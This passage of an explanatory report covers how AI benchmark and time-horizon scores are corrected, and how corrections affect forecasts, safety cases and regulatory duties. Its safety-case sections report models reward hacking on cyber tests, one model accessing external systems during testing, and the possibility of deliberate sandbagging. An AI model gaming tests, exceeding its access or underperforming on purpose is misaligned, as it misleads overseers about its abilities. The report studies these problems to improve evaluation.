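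OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote but did not mention that Sol had used a different one. It knew how much a harness could affect scores because it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) in July. The ARC Prize Foundation promised to publish results from both harnesses with clear labels, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the difference.

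### OpenAI withdraws three mathematics manuscripts

A month after the Astra launch, OpenAI handled a different correction much more openly. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 unsolved mathematical problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that the public repository would include procedures for revising and citing the manuscripts. It also supplied computer-checkable versions of many proofs.

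OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI announced the withdrawals in the change history file it maintains in the manuscripts' repository.

OpenAI attached an explanation of the error to each of the three mathematics manuscripts it withdrew. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws any paper it cannot repair.

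The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, but one day of checking is too short to estimate how many contain errors. More usefully, OpenAI traced the mistake into the two manuscripts that depended on it. Such tracing is easier in mathematics than with benchmark scores, because proofs cite the results they use.

### What a usable correction notice contains

The notices from Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI and OpenAI each contain some of what a reader needs.

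| Notice | Old and new values | Cause | Date | Effect on other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, OB-1's time limits | Neither | Yes | Yes | OB-1 left and regained first place |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Both, for selected agents and models | Yes | Yes | Changes shown for the repaired tasks |
| Epoch AI, version 2.0.0 | Neither | Yes | Yes | Older results left out of the default graph |
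| OpenAI, footnote on Sol's hacking score | Both | Yes | No | None given |
| OpenAI, withdrawn manuscripts | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Two dependent manuscripts withdrawn |

Readers of a correction need the old score to recognise the number they have already used, and the new score to replace it. They need the cause to judge whether other scores might have the same fault. A bug in one company's harness may affect only that company's results, but a wrong answer key affects everyone who used the benchmark. With the date, readers can distinguish work that relied on the old score before the correction from work that repeated it afterwards.

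A notice should also list the comparisons that changed. If OpenAI had written a notice for its edits to Fable 5.1's score, it could have said that Astra's lead on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 10 points, not 20. When the harness changes, the notice should identify any scores in the same table that still come from the old harness.

For the invented model audited in the first section, a complete notice could be this short:

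> **12 March 2026.** We have changed Model A's score from 80% (400 of 500 tasks) to 81.1% (365 of 450). We regraded stored attempts after finding 30 reward hacks, which we now count as failures, and 50 broken tasks, which we removed. Model B previously tied with Model A at 80% but now scores 87.8%. These results are not comparable with scores on the original 500 tasks. The labels for all 50 removed tasks are in the attached file.

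The publisher should keep the old score visible beside the new one and put the correction notice there too, not only on social media as Sakana did. A version number and a permanent link would help people who copy the score elsewhere. The publisher can list only the comparisons it knows about, so forecasters and other users still have to record which version of a score they relied on.

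## A corrected time-horizon estimate and the forecasts and policy claims built on it

Many forecasts of AI progress start from METR's time horizon, which measures what a model can do by how long the same tasks take people. METR revised the measure in January 2026 and corrected a mistake in it that March. By then forecasters, journalists and campaigners had been quoting the figures for a year.

### From task results to a time horizon

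METR tests models on about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR has paid skilled professionals to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time:

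chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and about 71 minutes when β is 0.6.

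A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

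### The January revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, a grader had errors or models could easily exploit the task. METR also moved to a different harness. It re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Under Terminal-Bench's numbering rules, this would have been version 2.0 because the changes required new runs.

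| Period covered by the trend | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row shows only part of the change because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The trend since 2023 became steeper because older models' estimated horizons fell while newer models' rose. The estimates fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5.

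METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a small share to the new harness. It also thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The revision therefore both corrected the estimate and changed what METR was measuring, and the published doubling times don't separate the two effects. The confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap heavily: 129–211 days in the old version and 107–161 days in the new one.

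The longest tasks remained a weak point. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but it had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

### A penalty that made the curves too shallow

The mistake that METR fixed on 3 March was in the curve fitting. Statisticians often use regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages a curve from following random noise. METR's code chose h and β to maximise this quantity:

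10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve predicts the passes and failures. A steeper curve has a larger β and therefore a larger penalty, so every fitted curve came out slightly too shallow.

By making the fitted curves shallower, the penalty had raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered weak models', with less effect on those in between. Suppose a strong model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, but there are few longer tasks to determine the rest of the curve. The curve reaches 50% at 11.3 hours with a slope of 0.8, and at 14.5 hours with a slope of 0.7. For a weak model, the results mostly determine the part of the curve where it usually fails, so a shallower curve puts the 50% point at a shorter task.

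In a later note on its modelling choices, METR reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but generally raised 80% horizons. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

To make this correction, METR only had to refit the curves to the existing passes and failures, without regrading or rerunning anything. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so a forecaster could refit the curves too.

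The full entry in the changelog on METR's time-horizon page reads, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It includes a date and a rough cause, but not which models' time horizons changed, in which direction or by how much. METR later provided the missing details in a note with a formula and a chart of old and new horizons for every model.

### The correction beside other sources of error

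Opus 4.6's confidence interval was far wider than the correction to its time-horizon estimate. Aigazine gives the original interval as 6 to nearly 98 hours, and the corrected interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. In its note, METR also tested other reasonable analytical choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty (the March correction) | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
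| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often up to a factor of two either way |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Allow for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

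The 40% drop came almost entirely from a handful of public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

METR also changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved its 50% point toward longer tasks. This is an awkward property for a measure of ability, and removing the penalty did not fix it.

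Giving every model the same slope predicted unseen results better than METR's usual method. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this and improved the predictions further with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

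Most of METR's alternatives lowered the horizons of recent models. However, METR averages only successful human attempts, and when ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28–47%. The direction of the remaining error is therefore uncertain. Doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

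### Moving a forecast date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach some threshold, and assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. If a correction lowers every horizon by 20%, models need extra time to make up the lost ground:

delay = doubling time × log2(1 / 0.8) = doubling time × 0.32

At 131 days per doubling, the delay is about 42 days. It would be 29 days at the faster rate of 89 days per doubling and 63 days at the slower rate of 196. The delay is the same for any threshold because the whole trend line moves down without changing its slope.

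METR's fix mostly affected recent models, so it also changes the slope of the trend line. In an invented example, two models released 1,048 days apart have horizons of 4 minutes and 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours), which is eight doublings of 131 days each. If a correction cuts only the later horizon by 20%, to 819 minutes, the same period contains 7.68 doublings, and the doubling time used to project future horizons rises to 136.5 days.

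| Days from the later model's release until models reach | Original trend | Both horizons cut by 20% | Only the later horizon cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (160 hours) | 423 | 465 | 485 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 900 | 942 | 982 |

With the tilt, the delay is 62 days for the nearer threshold and 82 days for the farther one. A real trend is based on more than two models, so the size of the tilt depends on how many of the recent models' estimates changed and by how much.

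The 62-day delay from the March correction is still small compared with the uncertainty in the trend. With version 1.1's interval of 107 to 161 days per doubling, the time horizon would reach a working month in 345 to 520 days. The January revision had a larger effect than the correction, because it cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131 and so brought that date forward by about 110 days.

METR's estimated doubling time barely changed after the fix. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later estimate of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, compared with 131 days before. The later fit may include newer models, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

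### Who picked up the correction

Forecasters who published after the fix could use the corrected figure from the start. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had joined METR, had predicted in mid-January that the leading time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. On 5 March, two days after the fix, she abandoned that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. The article uses the corrected estimate of 12 hours and its interval.

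Either figure would have changed Cotra's mind. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally and also notes that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. A mistake in the fitted slope can't change that count, though the count still depends on reliable graders and on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

Epoch AI's data page, *METR Time Horizons*, takes its values directly from METR's analysis. By 21 March it listed Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Metavert, an online reference site, lists the new value and also gives the old one, 14.5 hours, and the reason for the change.

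Other pages kept the old number. An entry in *AGI Progress Journal*, a private forecasting newsletter, uses 14.5 hours (870 minutes) for Opus 4.6 and 6.6 hours (394 minutes) for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It calculates a doubling time of 49 days from the 56 days between the two models, and suggests that Anthropic had made a particular breakthrough. The corrected horizons of about 12 and 5.9 hours would give a doubling time of 55 days. A larger problem is that both horizons are so uncertain that a growth rate calculated from these two points alone is unreliable.

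News reports in February had also spread the uncorrected results. Six days before the correction, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that the latest results had taken the mood from "feverish to panicked".

A blog post by the software company MindStudio, *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*, misreports the direction of the modelling problem. It says that using the same slope for every model would raise the published numbers by about 35%. METR's figures imply that a shared slope would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 30% and raise its 80% horizon by about 37%, so the error may come from confusing the two horizons.

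The same confusion could mislead readers of forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Readers have checked the scenario against 80% horizons. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the four hours that the scenario's curve implied for the end of 2025. Someone who heard only that METR had lowered its horizons might conclude that models were even further behind the curve, although the correction generally raised the 80% figures. It is unclear whether the AI Futures Project changed any forecast because of the correction.

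It is also unclear whether the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI capabilities and risks, includes a correction. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for that report. METR's one-line notice did not list any publications that relied on the old values, and their publishers have no obligation to follow METR's changelog.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard depends on SWE-Bench Pro scores rather than the time-horizon estimate. When CAIS adopted the benchmark in April 2026, it said the dashboard would help to "ground AI safety discussions". CAIS had already closed the leaks that let agents copy fixes, but it had not fixed the faulty tests and instructions that OpenAI's audit found in July. It is unclear whether CAIS has since added a warning or changed its scores.

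### Trends, rankings and thresholds

Policy arguments mainly use capability results as evidence of a trend ("abilities are doubling every few months"), a ranking ("this company's model is ahead") or a threshold ("models can now do a day's work"). A correction that invalidates one of these claims may not affect the others.

An error that multiplies every score by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but an error that grows over time can. Examples include a penalty that inflates only the newest models' scores and reward hacking that becomes more common as models improve. ErnestScribbler suggests another possible error of this kind, which can't be ruled out from METR's public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

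Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The March correction barely weakens a case based on rapid exponential growth. The choice of starting year affects the estimated growth rate more, with METR's own doubling times ranging from 89 to 196 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay subtitled "Now 10x/Year", uses the faster recent growth to support a median forecast of three years to artificial general intelligence. Its author also expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, which affects the forecast far more than the correction does.

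**Rankings** survive errors that affect all models about equally. After the correction Opus 4.6 was still well ahead of GPT-5.2, and it would stay ahead even at the 7 hours 11 minutes METR calculated from private tasks alone. Errors that affect models differently are more dangerous. CAIS found that SWE-Bench Pro scores depended heavily on the agent software:

| Model | Score reported by its developer | CAIS's score with the same simple agent for both |
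|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |

OpenAI's model leads in one column and Anthropic's in the other, even though no tasks were repaired or removed. An official who wanted to know which company was ahead would need to choose the agent software before considering the broken tasks.

**Threshold** claims can be overturned by any error that changes the level of a score, even one that leaves the trend and the ranking alone, so they are safer when the score clears the threshold by a wide margin. The claim that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of more than four hours holds at 14.5 hours, at 12 hours, and at 5.3 hours, the bottom of the corrected interval. The claim that its horizon exceeded an eight-hour working day also survived the correction, but it fails on the private tasks alone and under METR's rough adjustment for errors in the human times, which gives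 7 hours 38 minutes. At 80% reliability, the horizon was only a little over an hour, far short of a working day.

With a sharp threshold, readers may also treat a small change as decisive, as politicians did with Reinhart and Rogoff's 90% debt level. A policy that took effect at a 14-hour horizon would have applied to Opus 4.6 in February and stopped applying in March, though the model hadn't changed.

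Some thresholds, such as a 40-hour working week, were beyond what version 1.1 of the test could measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with that version's tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

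An accurate time horizon is not enough to support claims about real jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons, extrapolated from another index of AI ability, with data on research work inside two AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because METR did not measure these horizons itself, the comparison doesn't show that its scores are wrong by that much. But if the gap is even a tenth of that size, an official who reads a benchmark horizon as the length of real projects AI can do is making a far larger error than the one METR fixed in March.

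## Updating safety cases and risk reports when a score changes

Some developers use a capability threshold to decide whether a model is safe to release. If a correction moves the model's score across the threshold, the reasoning behind the release may no longer hold. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

### How a score supports a safety claim

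Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument, in which a developer sets a "red line" for each dangerous ability and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out an inability argument for hacking. Their template contains claims about the model, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. It leads from a broad claim to a test score in five steps:

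1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It divides this claim into smaller ones about particular dangers. For example, the model might help a technical person who is not a hacking expert to attack critical infrastructure.
3. It makes the smaller claim more precise by naming a level of skill. Even with the model's help, this person could not find and exploit security flaws as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice".
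4. It uses hacking exercises in place of real attacks, and bases a threshold on how well apprentices would do on them.
5. It reports that the model scored below the threshold.

Goemans and colleagues also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim may be false despite the evidence. For example, commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose exercises the model does badly on.

The template covers scores that are too low in detail. Evaluators may not have tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). The template assumes that these are the only important causes of underestimation. Broken tasks can also cause it, because no amount of prompting will help a model pass a test that rejects correct answers. Elsewhere, the template addresses this problem by requiring evidence that the exercises are suitable and suggesting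 independent reviews to rule out serious errors.

### Why the direction of an error matters

When reward hacks inflate a score, forecasters overestimate progress. If a safety case argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability, an inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may delay a release or add safeguards it didn't need. It is worse when broken tasks hold the score down, because the developer may then release a dangerous model without enough protection.

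Leaderboard checks often miss this second error because some maintainers, such as Terminal-Bench's, review only passing attempts. Broken tasks may also be common in safety testing, because the automated audit of 168 benchmarks reported major issues more often in safety benchmarks than across the full set.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes one precaution against misleadingly low scores. The company tested several versions of the model from different points in training and considered all of their scores. This protects against relying on one weak version, but it doesn't help when an exercise has a wrong answer key, because every version would fail.

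An inflated score is more dangerous than a deflated one when a high score is reassuring, as on tests that measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

### A correction that crosses the threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer considers a model too weak at hacking to be dangerous if it passes fewer than 20% of 50 exercises. The model passes eight, so the developer releases it. An audit later finds that 14 exercises are broken, and the model had failed all of them. A further check shows that four of the eight passes were reward hacks.

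| Step | Calculation | Score | Below 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 / 50 | 16% | Yes |
| Remove the 14 broken exercises | 8 / 36 | 22% | No |
| Also count the four hacks as failures | 4 / 36 | 11% | Yes |

The argument fails after the first correction and holds again after the second. If the developer acted on only the first correction, it might withdraw a model that the full audit would have cleared. Auditors who looked only for reward hacks would have reported 4/50 (8%) and seen no problem.

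If the maintainers instead repaired the 14 broken exercises and the developer reran the model on them, two more passes would reach the threshold (10/50).

The threshold may also need correcting. Suppose it came from a trial in which apprentices passed 10 of the 50 exercises. If they also failed all 14 broken ones, their corrected score is 10/36, or 28%, and the model's 22% is still below it. But if experts had chosen 20% by judging what that score would mean on sound exercises, the threshold would stay at 20% and the argument would fail. The developer therefore needs a record of how it set the threshold as well as how it measured the score.

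There are too few exercises for any of these scores to be conclusive. If the exercises are a random sample of the skill the developer wants to measure, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is about 8–29% for the published score, 12–38% after the first correction and 4–25% after the second. All three intervals include the 20% threshold. For the whole interval to fall below it, the model could pass no more than four of the 50 original exercises, or two of the 36 sound ones.

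### Whether a loophole is evidence of ability

Finding an unexpected way into a system is part of hacking, so the four hacks may be evidence of the model's ability to attack computers. Counting them as failures leaves that evidence out of the score, so the developer should examine how each one worked.

CAISI asks whether an agent used information that would be unavailable in the real-world setting the test imitates. GPT-5 did so when it passed a test using a downloaded walkthrough, since an attacker is unlikely to find one for a power company's private network. This pass shows that the model can search the web, but it is weak evidence of hacking skill.

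GPT-4o flooded a test server, which is a harder case because a real attacker might not care how the server went down. But the template's claim is about how much the model adds to a person's abilities, and flooding an unprotected server takes little expertise. CAISI also found that several models had discovered loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests weak tasks more than exceptional skill.

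If a model instead gets an answer by breaking into the grader's computer, it has carried out a real attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A developer that simply marked such an attempt as a failure would discard its best evidence of the model's ability.

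The developer can score the exercise as a failure and assess the trajectory separately. In the invented case, 11% is a fair score if the model looked up all four answers online. If it got even one by breaking into another computer, the developer should not rely on the 11%, because the exercises missed an ability that the trajectory shows directly.

A model's use of a loophole may also be evidence about whether it can be trusted. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 covers reward hacking in its alignment assessment, separately from the cyber tests. A model that looks up answers against instructions may be no better at cyberattacks, but the behaviour weakens any argument that relies on the model behaving well.

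### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case that the developer stops updating at release will not reflect an audit published three months later. In a dynamic safety case, the developer monitors the evidence and revises the argument while the model is in use. Feakins and colleagues describe this practice as standard in other safety-critical industries, where a safety case lasts from early development until the system is retired.

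For the invented model, the developer could keep these records:

| Part of the dynamic safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependency link | The claim that the model is weak at hacking depends on version 1.0 of the exercises, their grader and the apprentices' results |
| Defeater | Broken exercises may be holding the score down |
| Monitored indicator | The number of exercises that auditors have confirmed as broken |
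| Rule for reopening the decision | Reassess the release if that number reaches five |

With eight passes, the score reaches 20% once auditors remove ten failed exercises (8/40). The rule starts the review after five removals, when the score could be as high as 17.8% (8/45), to give the developer time to investigate.

*Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, recommends recording what event would activate each one and how often that event is likely to happen. It also notes that current frameworks typically have no way to revisit a speculative defeater when conditions change. For example, the possibility of broken exercises is speculative at release but becomes concrete when someone publishes an audit.

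Dependency links also show which other decisions to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 says the company released the model with the same level of safeguards as Opus 4.6 because it performed at or below Opus's level on automated tests. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated Opus, it would have to reconsider the decision on Sonnet too. A fault that lowered only Sonnet's scores could also undermine the comparison.

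### How large a safety margin should be

With a safety margin, a claim can still hold despite some error in the score. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively, so that a model that does somewhat better in the real world than in the test is still not dangerous. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, tells developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

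Past audits would justify a large margin. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and the same share of the 50 invented exercises would be 21. If the model had failed all 21 and they were then dropped, its score would stay below 20% only if it had passed five or fewer of the other 29. Its published score would have to be 10% or lower. This is a severe test, but it shows that a score of 16% leaves little margin below a threshold of 20%.

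Margins can also be hard to measure. Anthropic's early safety policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review, kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its methods, so it used observations and rough estimates.

### What happens when an inability argument fails

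Goemans and colleagues want developers to write two procedures before release, one for revising the safety case if monitoring uncovers a new risk and one for taking the model offline quickly if the safety argument is failing. The second does not work for a model that anyone can download, because copies will remain in use. The safety case for such a model needs more foresight and perhaps a wider safety margin.

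A model may still be safe even if the inability argument fails. The developer may be able to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model can cause harm but reliably does not. Either argument needs its own evidence, so the developer cannot simply substitute it when the score changes.

Developers of the strongest models already have to make this kind of change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber ability in its Astra model. The measures it described include automatic monitoring of Astra's written reasoning and security staff who can interrupt high-risk activity. Because this safety case relies on safeguards, testing whether the monitors work would do more to settle it than correcting a hacking score.

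When Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic had ruled this out. Anthropic still concluded that the model lacked the ability, based mainly on staff impressions and an employee survey. It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage. Corrected benchmark scores could not overturn a conclusion based mostly on staff judgement, but an employee survey is also harder for outsiders to audit than a set of tasks.

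### Criticisms of safety cases

Some critics doubt that safety cases improve decisions. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Safety engineers also worry about "paper safety", in which managers use a document merely to approve a decision they have already made.

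Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the objection in principle, but a developer that has already released a model still has an incentive to defend it. In the invented case, the developer might search hard for reward hacks to bring the 22% score back under the threshold, then stop before looking for more broken exercises. An independent auditor who examined both passes and failures would make this less likely.

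*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that defects in safety arguments can create unjustified confidence, and cites work that partly attributes several aviation incidents to such defects.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers' safety cases focus too heavily on tests at the time of release. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not only because it doesn't crash in tests. They also criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for giving no argument that connects its evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

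This criticism matters for corrections because a safety case that rests on one test can fail if that test is found to be flawed. If the developer had also removed dangerous material from the training data and checked the effect, a corrected score would only weaken the case. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template is a proof of concept and that a complete safety case covering a model's whole life does not seem feasible yet.

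A dynamic safety case can also produce too many warnings. If every edit to a benchmark starts a full review, staff may start to ignore the alerts (alarm fatigue). *Defeater Cards* suggests automated monitoring or a streamlined review for threats that occur often. Version numbers like Terminal-Bench's could help sort the updates, so that a person steps in only when a new score comes close to the threshold. People would still need to check a sample of the other updates in case a serious change had been labelled as minor.

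Rerunning the model may be the cheapest part of an update. At about $3.70 per attempt, the price in the study of candidate Terminal-Bench tasks, ten new attempts at each of the 14 repaired exercises would cost about $520. Expert audits and trials with human participants cost far more. Withdrawing a product would also mean losing revenue, and Goemans and colleagues list the strong incentive against withdrawal as a defeater. A written rule for reopening the decision makes a bad result harder to ignore, but a developer that enforces its own rule can still change it.

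### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's chapter of the Code of Practice contains the most specific duties to update a risk assessment. Developers can follow the code voluntarily or show compliance with the EU's AI Act in another way, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

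A developer that signs the chapter must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and how large the safety margin is. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For the invented model, one such condition would be auditors removing ten failed exercises.

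The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its justification has been "materially undermined". The chapter's examples include developments that suggest the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. In the invented case, a correction from 16% to 22% would clearly qualify, because the justification depended on a score below 20%. A correction from 16% to 11% would not trigger this duty, since it strengthens the justification.

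An updated report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. If the developer can no longer call the risk acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding.

The deadlines are flexible. The developer must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its own managers approving it, and has a "reasonable amount of time" to reach that point. It can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it submits an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so a minor error might remain uncorrected for that long.

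The public may not see the correction, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can also leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office might therefore receive a corrected score while forecasters keep using the old one.

### California's law and company policies

The transparency section of California's SB 53, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It does not expressly require them to correct a summary after finding an error.

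The section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers added this exemption while revising the bill and reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The hypothetical developer would probably be protected for publishing 16% before anyone knew about the broken exercises. If it repeated the figure after confirming the audit, it would have a much harder time claiming good faith. The text is unclear on whether leaving the old report online without a warning would count as repeating it.

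Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, commits the company to reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also commits the company to extra reports, mainly when it deploys a model significantly more capable or risky than those it has already analysed.

Neither trigger mentions an error in an old evaluation. Each new report must review changes in safeguards and some earlier decisions to use models inside the company, including whether those decisions still look reasonable given new information. Anthropic could discuss a corrected score there, but the policy does not explicitly require it to. The policy also provides for an outside review roughly once a year, but that review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

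OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A wrong score in the capabilities report could therefore affect both the group's advice and the leaders' decision. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. To the extent that OpenAI follows the code, it would have to update its report if a correction materially undermined its risk assessment.

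According to eWeek, OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August, after the incident in its cyber tests. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes safety cases, as Feakins and colleagues note, so a corrected score could similarly affect its release decisions.

### Amended system cards

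There are few clear public examples of developers amending a system card after an evaluation error, and the corrections are small. Anthropic puts a dated list of changes at the front of its cards. After improving its cheating-detection software, it corrected scores for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find information online, and one score for Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam.

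| Model and test | Old score | New score | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | Found three more cases of cheating |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Marked three passes as wrong |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Reran 11 questions, of which eight were still correct |
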